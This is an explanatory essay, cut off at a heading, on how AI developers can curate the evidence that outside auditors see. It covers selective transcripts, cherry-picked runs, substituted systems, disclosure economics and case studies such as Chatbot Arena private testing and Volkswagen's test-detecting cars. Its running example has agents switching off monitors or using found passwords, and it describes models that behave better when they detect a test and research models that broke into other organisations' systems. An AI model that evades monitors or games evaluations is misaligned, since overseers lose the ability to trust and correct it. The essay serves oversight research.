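# How verification can stop an AI developer from choosing what outside monitors see

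## What does it mean to curate what an auditor sees?

Companies that build advanced AI systems increasingly let independent people or organizations, called outside evaluators or auditors, examine their systems, records or practices and report on them. Most of this checking is voluntary. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that in late September executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a document that includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. But no uniform rules govern this work, and NPR describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and the companies they assess. Much of the imbalance concerns evidence, because the developer has all of it and the evaluator usually sees only what the developer hands over.

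Suppose a developer keeps 10,000 transcripts of its AI agents at work, an agent being an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. In 50 of the transcripts an agent does something it should not, such as switching off a monitor or using a password it happened to find. An evaluator asks how the agents behave, and the developer sends 200 transcripts, all of them clean. Nobody has forged anything. The evaluator can compare every line with the original files and will find no discrepancy, and will still come away with a false belief about the agents. (A random 200 would have included one of the bad transcripts on average.)

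This is curated disclosure: showing evidence that may be true in every item but that someone chose so that the whole misleads.

### Correctness and completeness

Evidence is correct if what it shows is true, and complete if nothing is missing that would change the auditor's conclusion. The 200 transcripts are correct but incomplete. Evidence can be complete without including everything. The developer held back 9,800 transcripts, and the evaluator would have learned nothing new from 9,750 of them, but only the developer knows which 50 matter.

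Checking the 200 more carefully will not help, for a reason accountants have long known. An auditor can write to every customer on a company's list of receivables, the debts customers owe it, and confirm each one. But this procedure starts from the list, so it cannot find debts the list leaves out. The PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, states that "confirming recorded receivables cannot be relied on to reveal unrecorded receivables".

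Nuclear inspectors make the same distinction. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that a state's declaration is correct, to show that nobody has diverted the declared nuclear material, and that it is complete, to show that there is no undeclared material. Historically, inspectors began with correctness. An article in the IAEA's Bulletin says that they cannot verify completeness effectively without a high degree of cooperation from the state, but a state with something to hide has the least reason to cooperate.

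Good record-keeping does not remove the difficulty either. Some logs chain their entries together, so deleting or altering one later breaks the chain. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for the legal supervision of AI agents, points out that an action nobody logged leaves no gap in such a chain. It proposes forcing every outward action of an agent through a checkpoint that records the action before carrying it out. The auditor then has to establish instead that nothing can bypass the checkpoint.

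### Four points of control

A developer can influence an evaluation in four ways. It can choose what to declare, affect which items the evaluator examines, present a substitute for the real item, and filter what reaches the public.

In its declaration, the developer might tell the evaluator about the coding agent it sells but omit an internal research agent, which produced all 50 of the bad transcripts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for third-party audits of leading AI companies, calls the resulting mistake portfolio blindness. Developers usually run several systems, including intermediate versions of a model, variants for particular customers, preview builds for partners, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An audit can correctly find that the flagship is well controlled but miss a riskier system, and the finding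 then misleads readers who take it to apply to the whole company.

In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) studied a small, simple case of the kind of selection applied to the 200 transcripts. A counterfactual explanation tells someone what would have had to be different for a model to decide otherwise. In their fictional example, a lender, Bob, rejects Alice's loan application and tells her that she would have succeeded with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. That is true, but she would also have succeeded had she identified as male. Bob had stated a preference for explanations that change as few facts as possible, so he should have given the one about gender. Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if it does not come first under the ranking rule that the provider was supposed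 to follow.

That definition helps an auditor only if the auditor knows the real rule, and the provider can pick a rule after looking at the options. In a second worked example, ranking explanations by the number of changed facts puts one involving gender first. Ranking them by the overall distance between the two applicants instead puts a harmless one that leaves gender alone first, with a distance of 1.025 against 1.044. Both rules are standard. Similarly, if the developer with the transcripts already knew that the 50 bad ones came from tasks the agents had abandoned, it could announce that it had selected "completed customer tasks". Hinns and colleagues found that even auditors with full access to the procedure for generating explanations could often not tell cherry-picked ones from the rest. Their setting is narrow, and agent transcripts may be easier to judge than loan explanations,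 but the developer has the same freedom to choose the rule after seeing the options.

A developer could also give the auditor a different system from the one customers use. For example, it could let the auditor test its agent with a strict filter while customers get the agent with a looser one. Even if the underlying model is the same in both, behaviour also depends on the company's instructions to the model, the tools it can use, the filters on its inputs and outputs, and the rules that route requests to one model or another. Unless auditors establish that the tested set-up matches the one in service, they learn only how the tested set-up behaves.

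The developer's last chance to curate is at publication. Suppose the evaluator finds some of the 50 transcripts, but the contract lets the developer remove the passage about them before the report appears. The public then does not learn what the evaluator found. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information, and that public material rarely shows whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding. Some deletions are justified, because a report can contain trade secrets or instructions for misuse. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) therefore asks only that a developer that withholds evidence state that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers.

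Brundage and colleagues note that auditors easily drift, often without anyone intending it, towards whatever is easiest to examine instead of whatever is riskiest. A busy employee who exports the tidiest 200 transcripts has not curated them in the sense defined above, yet the evaluator ends up equally wrong. There is also disagreement about how strongly developers are tempted to mislead evaluators deliberately. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) grants that a developer could understate the risks of models it uses only in-house if no outsider can check, but judges the incentives to mislead weak, and points to the Californian law SB 53, which requires developers to publish how they assess and reduce such risks. That judgement about motives does not help an evaluator tell an honest selection from a dishonest one.

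### When the evaluator looks

The developer can also use timing to its advantage at all four points. If it gets two weeks' notice of a visit, it can switch on the strict filter, retire an embarrassing internal tool or finish a clean batch of transcripts before the visitor arrives. Everything the visitor sees is then real, but it may not reflect how the developer operates on other days.

In *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulated a firm that reports a compliance figure in twelve rounds to an auditor who checks every third one. The firm knows the schedule, so it reports truthfully in the four audited rounds and adds five percentage points in the other eight, and the auditor measures a gap of zero. The measured gap is no longer zero when the auditor draws the schedule at random and keeps it private. In another variant,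 the firm reports figures that are two rounds old, so bad news arrives late.

A firm can also choose when to send less evidence. The simulated auditor allows for chance and flags a report only if it differs from the truth by more than 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), plus any tolerance the regulator grants, where p is the reported rate and n is the number of cases. Suppose the true rate is 35 percent and the firm reports 40. With 1,000 cases, the allowance is about 3 percentage points, and the auditor flags the report. With 100 cases, the allowance is nearly 10 points, and the same report passes. One strategy that Burnat and Davidson tested cuts the sample to a tenth whenever the true figure falls below a threshold. These experiments are synthetic and do not indicate how often real firms behave this way, but they show that an auditor needs some control over both the timing of reports and the sample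 size.

Changes made after the auditor's visit matter as much. A developer can give an agent a new tool, relax a filter, or change how requests are routed for some users or at certain hours, while the report on the old system stays online. Brundage and colleagues think an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want audit findings to lapse automatically once their assumptions no longer hold.

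### What access consists of

"Access" covers several different things. The most common is the ability to query a model and read its answers, which evaluators call black-box access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that black-box access can go beyond what customers get. The developer may switch off its filters, show the model's written reasoning, or supply a version trained to be helpful without refusing, so that the evaluator can see what the model could do if its safeguards failed.

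Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word. White-box access adds the full internals: the weights (the numbers set by training), the activity inside the network as it runs, and the ability to train the model further. One reason evaluators ask for white-box access is that some models can tell a test from real use and behave better in the test. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, calls this evaluation awareness. A model that behaves this way is itself curating what the auditor sees, whatever the developer intends, and its answers alone may not reveal it. Developers have reason to be cautious about giving access, because someone with enough next-word probabilities can work out the model's size and design, and a version that never refuses is useful to criminals.

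Training records show how a model was made, including the data, the training logs and the computing power used. They are among the most sensitive things a developer owns. Apollo Research suggests that an independent party could review such material and report only its conclusion, which would support the developer's claims without exposing the details. Internal documents include risk assessments, incident reports, minutes and records of who approved what. Interviews with staff can reveal where practice departs from written policy, and an employee may mention a system that isn't in any document.

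Short access periods limit all of these. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside bodies had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, while other assessments have run past 20 working days. An evaluator with a week will mostly run tests prepared beforehand. An evaluator with lasting, stable access to the same model can also repeat the developer's own tests, which makes it harder for the developer to report only its best runs.

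### Depth is not breadth

An evaluator can examine a model thoroughly and still learn almost nothing about the company running it. If the evaluator in the running example had the full weights of the model behind the agents, close study might show a tendency to misbehave under pressure. But the weights don't show what the agents did last March, whether the company runs a second model, how many training runs it carried out, or whether an incident took place.

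In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model shortly before release could not have caught an incident of that kind, because it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on procedures, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where its models run. Apollo Research wants evaluators to work inside the company with the same access as an employee. It has taken steps towards becoming such an evaluator, so it stands to benefit from this proposal, though its point about early versions holds regardless. In *Who checks what AI can do?* (*Science*, 2026), Holz credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with reporting that their research models had compromised other organisations' systems,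 but adds that nobody outside those labs could discover, reproduce or verify what had happened.

Even deep access to a model can mislead an auditor, because data from inside a network looks authoritative and few readers could tell if it came from a different model or run. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) warns that "access is not the same as usable evidence" and tests whether audit reports written by language models rely on internal evidence from the wrong case.

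### How much trust each kind of audit needs

No audit covers everything, so it helps to know what the auditors assumed. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit can support. An AAL-1 audit takes weeks to a few months and relies mostly on queries to one system. AAL-2 takes at least months and adds interviews across the company and access to some model internals and internal documents. At AAL-3, the auditors stay for years and may examine anything. AAL-4 is continuous and borrows from arms control, with unannounced inspections, several independent teams and rewards for whistleblowers.

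| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | What concealment the audit can detect |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | The company's own statements, largely at face value | No deliberate concealment; only glaring gaps between stated policies and documentation |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | That the sampled areas are representative and the company is not actively deceiving | Cherry-picked evaluation results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined |
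| AAL-3 (high) | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment; material misstatements; large undisclosed training runs, if the records of computing use are good enough |
| AAL-4 (very high) | That nobody has a wholly new evasion technique or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | Small hidden training runs; secret systems without safeguards; selective disclosure |

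The AAL-2 row lists cherry-picking as something auditors can catch, even though AAL-2 rests on the assumption that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. Auditors can catch it because they rerun a sample of the company's internal evaluations. If a developer ran a test five times and reported the best score, a sixth run will probably come out worse. But auditors can't rerun past work, so if the developer picks the sample of logs, the 200 clean transcripts will pass at AAL-2 much as they would at AAL-1. Rerunning the evaluations a developer reported also doesn't reveal any results it left out.

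Curating the 200 transcripts should fail at AAL-3, since the auditors can open the whole store of 10,000 themselves. The developer could still succeed by keeping the 50 out of the store and tampering with the monitoring that should have detected the omission. Brundage and colleagues therefore say that a very sceptical party would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high, and they list selective disclosure among the things an audit can detect only at AAL-4.

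They consider AAL-3 at least very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible, though AAL-4 might become feasible in late 2027 if significant investment begins soon. They roughly estimate costs of $300,000–$600,000 for an AAL-1 audit and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. For now, they recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for leading AI systems generally and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. An auditor working at AAL-2 could catch sloppiness and flattering test scores, but would still have to assume that nobody was actively hiding anything.

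## Why does silence not give a developer away?

An auditor who suspects that a developer is hiding something can assume the worst about whatever is missing, but the argument that this discourages hiding depends on conditions that AI developers rarely meet. Economists made that argument in the early 1980s. They worked out that if every audience assumed the worst, hiding evidence would bring no benefit. If this held for AI developers, any developer with decent evidence would be quick to show it, and auditors would need far less help than they do.

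### Why hiding should fail

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the idea with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the number. The seller may be vague or say nothing, but cannot lie. If the seller says "at least six", buyers can conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. If the seller says nothing, buyers can conclude that the box is empty.

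*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) shows the same result for a salesman who can conceal any data about a product but cannot misreport it. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone, buyers assume that anything the salesman withholds is unfavourable, so his best response is to disclose everything that matters.

Suppose each developer has one test result measuring how safe its system is, and results are spread evenly between 0 and 100. The audience, which could be an auditor, a regulator or the public, rates developers that publish at their actual results and all silent developers at the silent group's average. If only developers above 90 publish at first, the silent ones average 45, so a developer with a 60 would do better to publish. Once everyone above 45 has published, the silent average drops to 22.5. It then drops to 11.25 and so on toward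 0, until only the worst developer has nothing to gain by publishing.

Economists call this unravelling. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Smith, applies the same reasoning to students' grades and gives a short proof. If everyone below some threshold stayed silent, their average would be lower than the threshold, so those just under the threshold would gain by publishing. This rules out any threshold above the bottom of the scale.

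The argument works only if disclosure is free and the audience can check that what it sees is true. The audience must also agree on which results are better, draw the sceptical conclusion from silence and, above all, know that the evidence exists. Milgrom acknowledged that this last requirement is strong, since the buyer in his model can in effect verify the claim "I have reported everything I know". He suggested studying a case where the buyer does not know how many pieces of data the salesman holds, but did not pursue it. Grossman added in a footnote that a buyer can ask about a few specific facts, but that a house has so many possible defects that a buyer may not know what to ask.

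An auditor of an AI company is much more like the house buyer than the apple buyer. The developer that sent 200 clean transcripts did not even appear silent, because the auditor asked for evidence and got some.

### When there may be nothing to hide

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move their company's share price without affecting its future earnings. In his model, a manager may have no information, and one who has none cannot prove it. Managers with bad news can therefore stay silent, because investors cannot tell them apart from managers who have no information. Jung and Kwon (1988) extended the analysis in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*.

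Suppose the same developers, with quality spread evenly between 0 and 100, each have a test result only with probability q. Those without one never ran the test, or ran it and learned nothing, and their average quality is 50. Developers with results above some threshold T publish them, and all others stay silent. A developer whose result is exactly T must be indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so T must equal the average quality of all silent developers.

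The silent developers fall into two groups. Those without evidence make up a share 1 − q of all developers and average 50. Those hiding a result below T make up a share q × T/100 and average T/2. The condition is therefore

T = [(1 − q) × 50 + q × (T/100) × (T/2)] / [(1 − q) + q × (T/100)]

which has the solution

T = 100 × √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q)).

With q at 0.5, T is about 41. Among 1,000 developers, 500 have no evidence and average 50. About 207 others have a result below 41.4, and they average 20.7. Together, these 707 average 41.4, as the condition requires. With q at 0.9, T falls to about 24. These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, and nobody has measured them for real developers.

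| Probability that evidence exists | Developers with results below this stay silent | Share of silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 9 | 90% |
| 1 | 0 | – |

If there is a 0.9 chance that a developer has evidence, the audience knows that about two thirds of the silent developers are hiding a bad result. It cannot tell which ones, so it rates them all at 24. A developer with a result of 5 therefore gains 19 points by staying silent. Developers that have no evidence lose 26 points on average, and they cannot prove that they are hiding nothing.

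The audience cannot fix this by rating silence more harshly. Smith cites a finding by Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer that the equilibrium rating of silence is already the lowest average that any pattern of withholding could produce. A lower rating would underrate the silent group as a whole. Even slight doubt that the evidence exists has a large effect on the threshold, which falls below 5 only if the audience is about 99.7 percent sure.

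A safety test result can be missing for many innocent reasons. The developer may not have run the test, the run may have crashed, or the model may have refused so many questions that the score meant nothing. The paper *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose product tests are occasionally inconclusive. When the seller knows that the product is poor, he keeps quiet, and buyers cannot tell whether he is hiding a bad result or the test was inconclusive.

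Smith thinks the model suits clinical trials because their results are verifiable, greatly affect a company's value and arrive at times outsiders do not know. Safety tests on an unreleased AI model seem similar. He finds the model less convincing for earnings forecasts, because it is hard to see how a firm could know nothing useful about its own earnings. For the same reason, an auditor should not believe a developer that claims to have no records of its own agents. But the auditor may well be unsure whether those records contain anything bad, and a developer can exploit that doubt by sending only the good ones.

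Withholding sometimes comes to light later. Jung and Kwon describe a case in which investors learn bad news independently, and managers then release information showing that things are not as bad as feared. The release reveals that the managers had been withholding it. Similarly, a developer that responds to reports of an incident with reassuring test results from months earlier shows that it already had them. This is of limited use to an auditor, because it happens after the event and because a developer whose results are worse than people fear will still say nothing.

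### When disclosure costs something

Suppose now that everybody knows the evidence exists, but publishing it has a cost to the developer, c. In the standard model, which Smith sets out from Verrecchia (1983), a developer publishes only when its result minus c is at least as good as the rating it would get by staying silent. If results are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and developers below a threshold T stay silent, then the silent developers average T/2, and that is the rating they get. The threshold is therefore where T − c = T/2, which gives T = 2c. At a cost of 10 points, developers below 20 stay silent. At a cost of 50, no developer publishes, even with a nearly perfect result.

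A developer may stay silent because producing and verifying the evidence takes work, or because it would be harmed if rivals learned from the evidence. Smith points out that the effect on rivals depends on the news. Revealing a big technical lead may discourage them, which gives a company a reason to publish, but revealing strong demand for a product they all sell will attract them. He also cites Wagenhofer (1990), who found equilibria in which a firm discloses only middling results, because very good ones would provoke an outsider to act against it. An AI developer might similarly fear that a very high score on a test of dangerous capabilities would bring in regulators. A missing score could then mean either a weak model or an alarmingly strong one, and the audience can't tell which.

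There is good evidence that costs of this kind matter. Smith reviews research finding that companies often redact contracts they must file with the US securities regulator. Managers on conference calls sometimes refuse to give amounts, locations or dates that they plainly know, and the researchers attribute this to a wish to protect commercial secrets.

If the audience knows the cost of disclosure, it can still learn something from silence. At a cost of 10, it can infer that a silent developer has a result below 20. But outsiders seldom know the cost. A reader who finds a page missing from a safety report cannot tell whether publishing it would have helped a competitor, helped a criminal or embarrassed the company. The developer can claim any of these, and it gains by exaggerating the first two.

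Grossman considered guarantees as a solution when buyers cannot check a product's quality but can see when it breaks. The seller can promise to compensate them if it does, and a seller who offers less than a full guarantee reveals that the product is poor. Guarantees work less well for AI, because an agent that quietly switches off a monitor may leave no failure for outsiders to see, and a serious accident could cost more than the developer can pay.

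These models are too pessimistic in one respect. Real managers often disclose bad news, and Smith cites a 2020 analysis by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma that found voluntary disclosure models cannot explain how often. In the models, managers care only about the current share price, but real managers may also want a reputation for candour or fear a lawsuit. AI developers volunteer bad news too, as some did about the break-ins by their research models. Such disclosures are a reason to doubt that developers hide everything they can, but they do not help an audience work out whether a developer that has admitted one problem is concealing a worse one.

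### Audiences that are too trusting

Unravelling also needs an audience that assumes the worst about silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in a laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. They paired senders with receivers. Senders had private information about quality and could either report it truthfully or withhold it, and receivers had to act on what they were told or not told. Participants earned cash based on their own decisions, other people's decisions and chance. Because disclosure was verifiable, theory predicted unravelling.

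Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to react, and on average they predicted this accurately. Many receivers, as senders expected, were not sceptical enough about missing information unless they had repeated feedback.

A small amount of trust is enough to produce this. Go back to the developers who all have evidence and can publish it for free. Suppose that a fifth of the audience rates silence at 50, as if it meant nothing, while the rest are properly sceptical, and that developers care about their average rating. The threshold then satisfies T = 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × T/2, which gives about 17. If half of the audience is trusting, the threshold is about 33. (These figures are again an illustration and do not come from the experiment.)

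Professional auditors may be warier than participants in a laboratory game, but they get little of the feedback that helped those participants, because readers of a safety report rarely find out what it left out. A column on VoxEU, an economics site, argues that policymakers should help customers to "understand the sound of silence". In practice, this means telling people that something is missing instead of hoping that they will notice.

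### The best of ten

So far each developer has had at most one result. In practice, a developer can run a test many times and publish whichever result it likes, and that result will be genuine. If scores are normally distributed across runs (a bell curve), the best of 10 will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. A single run would score that high only about 6 percent of the time.

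Suppose a system's true average score on a safety test is 70, with a standard deviation of 4 points.

| Runs | Expected best result, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 72 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 76 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 80 |

An auditor who knows that there were 10 runs, and roughly how much scores vary, can subtract 6 points and get back to 70. In a version of this in Milgrom's article, a salesman has N results but the buyer can take in only k of them, so the salesman shows the k best. The buyer is not fooled, but only because he knows that there are other results and assumes that they are no better than the worst one he has seen.

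An auditor who does not know the number of runs cannot make this correction. If she thinks 1 and 10 runs are equally likely, and knows nothing else about the system, her best correction is to subtract about 3 points. That underrates a developer that ran the test once and overrates one that ran it 10 times. The honest developer loses out again, and has a reason to run the test 10 times next time. The same problem arises on public leaderboards when a developer privately tests several unreleased versions of a model and publishes the best score. If the developer then releases the version that scored best, part of the gain may be real, but part of it is still luck.

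Selection does not always harm the audience. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) compared the highest results from a larger pool with the same number of results drawn at random. They found that with normally distributed noise, the selected results are more informative if the audience anticipates the selection.

The best of 10 runs is almost always fairly lucky, and by a similar amount each time, so its standard deviation is about 0.59 times that of a single run. An auditor who knows that she is looking at the best of 10 can correct for the luck and get a better estimate than one random run would have given her. She would do better still with all 10, since the standard deviation of their average is about 0.32 times that of a single run. *Strategic Sample Selection Benefitting a Decision Maker*, a summary from the University of Copenhagen, describes an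 examiner who could ask questions at random or let the candidate pick favourites from a larger batch. On this analysis, letting the candidate pick can be the better test.

The exact condition depends on the reverse hazard rate, the probability density at a given result divided by the probability of a result no higher than that. Selection helps if the ratio of this rate for a better system to the rate for a worse one rises with the result, and harms if the ratio falls. An earlier version of the paper, by Di Tillio and colleagues in 2017, lists sufficiently thick tails among the conditions under which selection can do harm. If extremely high scores are common enough, the best of 10 runs mostly measures how lucky the luckiest run was. With exponential noise, which has a longer upper tail than the bell curve, the best of 10 varies about 1.24 times as much as a single run.

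Tests with only two outcomes are the more serious problem for AI audits. An agent that misbehaves in half of its runs will still produce at least one clean run in 10 about 99.9 percent of the time. An auditor who is shown that clean run learns almost nothing, even if she knows that there were nine others. The developer could have sent the 200 clean transcripts even if all the other 9,800 had been bad. So knowing the total would not have been enough to protect the auditor. She also needed either to choose the 200 herself or to know what the developer was leaving out.

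### What outsiders have to know

Silence counts against a developer only if outsiders know what evidence exists. They might learn this from a list of tests that every developer must run before release, or from records kept by someone other than the developer. In the illustration above, raising the audience's confidence that evidence exists from 50 to 99 percent cuts the threshold for silence from 41 to 9. The list also helps developers that really have nothing to show, because they can point to it.

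Outsiders also need to know how many attempts the developer made, including those with other model versions, instructions or scoring methods. Someone has to record each attempt before its result is known, because a developer that counts its attempts afterwards can leave out the failures.

A developer that withholds something should at least say so, as the paper on DeepMind's safety case recommends. An audit report can also list the requests for access that the developer refused. The laboratory results suggest that many readers will otherwise treat a gap as if it meant nothing. A notice shows readers that the developer withheld something, though not what. This removes the protection that silent developers have in Dye's model, where readers cannot rule out that they had nothing to withhold.

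A cruder solution, requiring developers to hand over everything, could backfire. Grossman warned that under very broad disclosure laws, sellers protect themselves by disclosing so much information, much of it irrelevant, that the disclosures are too noisy to reveal quality. A developer could hide 50 bad transcripts just as effectively by burying them among millions of harmless ones as by leaving them out.

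## What went wrong when the party under review chose the evidence?

Outsiders sometimes learn what evidence a company left out, often years later. In each of the four cases below, one for each point of control, they learned enough to measure how misleading the evidence was without it. Only one case concerns AI.

### Facebook's missing users

Social Science One, a consortium founded in 2018, gave academics access to Facebook data. Its main dataset recorded how often users viewed, clicked and shared each web address, broken down by country, age, gender and political leaning. Researchers believed that it covered all of Facebook's US users. In September 2021 Facebook acknowledged that the dataset left out about half of its US users, because it excluded everyone whose political leaning Facebook could not detect. Academics had by then used the data for two years in numerous studies, according to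 The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021).

Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher at the University of Urbino, found the gap by comparing the dataset with information Facebook had published that August about its top posts. The figures did not match, as ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* recounts. The company blamed a "technical error" and said it had told the affected partners itself. It also apologised on a call with about three dozen researchers, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*.

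Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) reran their analysis on the corrected data in an addendum to their research note *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*. Fake news made up 10 percent of clicks for December 2018 in the original dataset but 7 percent in the corrected one, because the users missing from the original clicked on fake news much less often. The omission made Facebook look worse than it was, at least on this measure, which is some evidence that nobody planned it.

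A second omission distorted the data more but did less harm, because researchers knew about it. The dataset left out every address that users had publicly shared fewer than 100 times, and fake news was over-represented among the addresses that remained. In a representative panel run by the research company Nielsen, fake news made up only 2.5 percent of clicks from Facebook, so even the corrected dataset overstates it about threefold. Allen and colleagues could work out the filter's effect by applying it to the Nielsen panel, which raised the panel's figure to 7 percent. Before the correction, the figure in Facebook's dataset was 10 percent. The gap was in effect a measurement of the missing users, but Allen and colleagues did not know that any were missing, so they had to consider other explanations, such as the difference between phones and desktop computers.

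News outlets reported the omission as an error, and nothing made public contradicts this. But a company that wanted to hide half of its users could have handed over the same file and, once caught, offered the same explanation. To tell the difference, an outsider would have needed to see how Facebook built the dataset, including the code that selected the users and evidence of what its staff knew at the time.

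### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type in a request, see answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores and publishes a ranking that is influential in the industry. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that developers could test several unnamed versions of a model there, see the scores privately, and publish the genuine score of the version they preferred without disclosing the others.

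Several of the authors work at Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard. In November 2024 they asked the organisers why visitors saw Cohere's model so rarely, and learned in those discussions that some developers were privately testing several versions. They then collected about 5,800 of the site's match-ups from January to March 2025 to try to identify who had made the unnamed models. They attributed 10 to Google and 27 to Meta, which was testing them shortly before it released Llama 4. Including the site's separate leaderboard for image tasks brought Meta's total to 43. They found none from academic labs.

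Singh and colleagues never saw the scores of those private versions, so they could not show how much Meta or Google had gained. Instead, they ran a small experiment. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

The size of the advantage is disputed. The paper also simulates it, but reports about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena, which operates the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. In its own analysis, LMArena found a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes come in. LMArena also said that the two identical copies had overlapping margins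 of error, so the difference between them was ordinary noise.

That is correct, but a developer exploits ordinary noise when it picks the best score. The margins of error were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 11. The luckiest of 27 identical copies would therefore score about 20 points too high on average. This is much less than 100 points, but more than the 17 points that spanned four places in the ranking. More votes would shrink this error. LMArena also says private testing benefits users by helping developers find their best version, which is reasonable.

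LMArena also rejected the charge of favouritism. It said it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as LMArena's system could handle, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. If so, the rules were fairer to developers than Singh and colleagues suggest, but the public still could not know how many attempts a developer had made to get a given score.

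The version of Llama 4 that ranked so well was also not the one Meta released for download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operator said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the ranked version was customised to appeal to human voters. Meta therefore used both selection and substitution on the same leaderboard.

Arena's rules have since become stricter about lucky scores and swapped models, but not about how many versions a developer can test. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy as of April 30, 2026, still lets developers test several versions privately and withdraw them. If they release a model after testing it anonymously, the site marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. A developer that gives the public early access through the site must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the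 one it will release, and loses its place if the two differ. A later version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules.

Singh and colleagues had asked for more: permanent publication of every result, including those of private versions, and a public cap on private tests, for example three at a time. Collecting fresh votes removes the luck from the winning score, but a version tuned to please voters will keep pleasing them. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* mentions more than 300 pre-release tests, and the policy does not require the site to say how many each developer ran. The operator also promised in LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, since superseded, to release all the votes behind the public ranking so that anyone could reproduce it, but this would not recover the scores that developers chose not to publish.

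### Cars that were clean in the laboratory

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product that behaved differently under inspection than in use. US regulators tested new cars on laboratory rollers, using a fixed driving schedule that every manufacturer knew. Volkswagen's diesels passed, and the readings were accurate.

In 2014 engineers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements from three diesel cars driven in ordinary conditions, one of them from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had commissioned them to fit the cars with portable measuring equipment. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed at or below the limit, which showed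 that ordinary driving did not by itself push a diesel car so far over. Both Volkswagens met the standard when the Californian regulator tested them on rollers.

These measurements showed that the cars behaved differently on the road, but not why. Volkswagen told regulators that technical issues and unexpected driving conditions were responsible, and recalled cars to fix the supposed fault. California's regulator tested repaired cars and found they still emitted too much. Regulators made clear that they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels without an adequate explanation. In September 2015, more than a year after the road measurements appeared, the company admitted that it had designed the cars to recognise a test. It said that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software, and its chief executive apologised and resigned. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges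 in the United States.

Regulators responded by moving part of the testing out of the laboratory. Within days of the scandal, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that it would add tests reflecting normal driving and would not tell manufacturers what they were. The European Union had been working on a road test for several years and made it compulsory for new types of car from September 2017. At first, these cars could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, or 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre instead of 80. The size of that allowance suggests how far ordinary diesels had been exceeding their official figures.

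An outside evaluator of an AI model has a harder job than the engineers did. The engineers could obtain an ordinary car and measure it without Volkswagen's help. An evaluator can likewise buy access to a public AI product and use statistical tests to compare it with the model they audited, but they cannot do this with a model that the developer uses only in-house.

### Antidepressant trials and the journals

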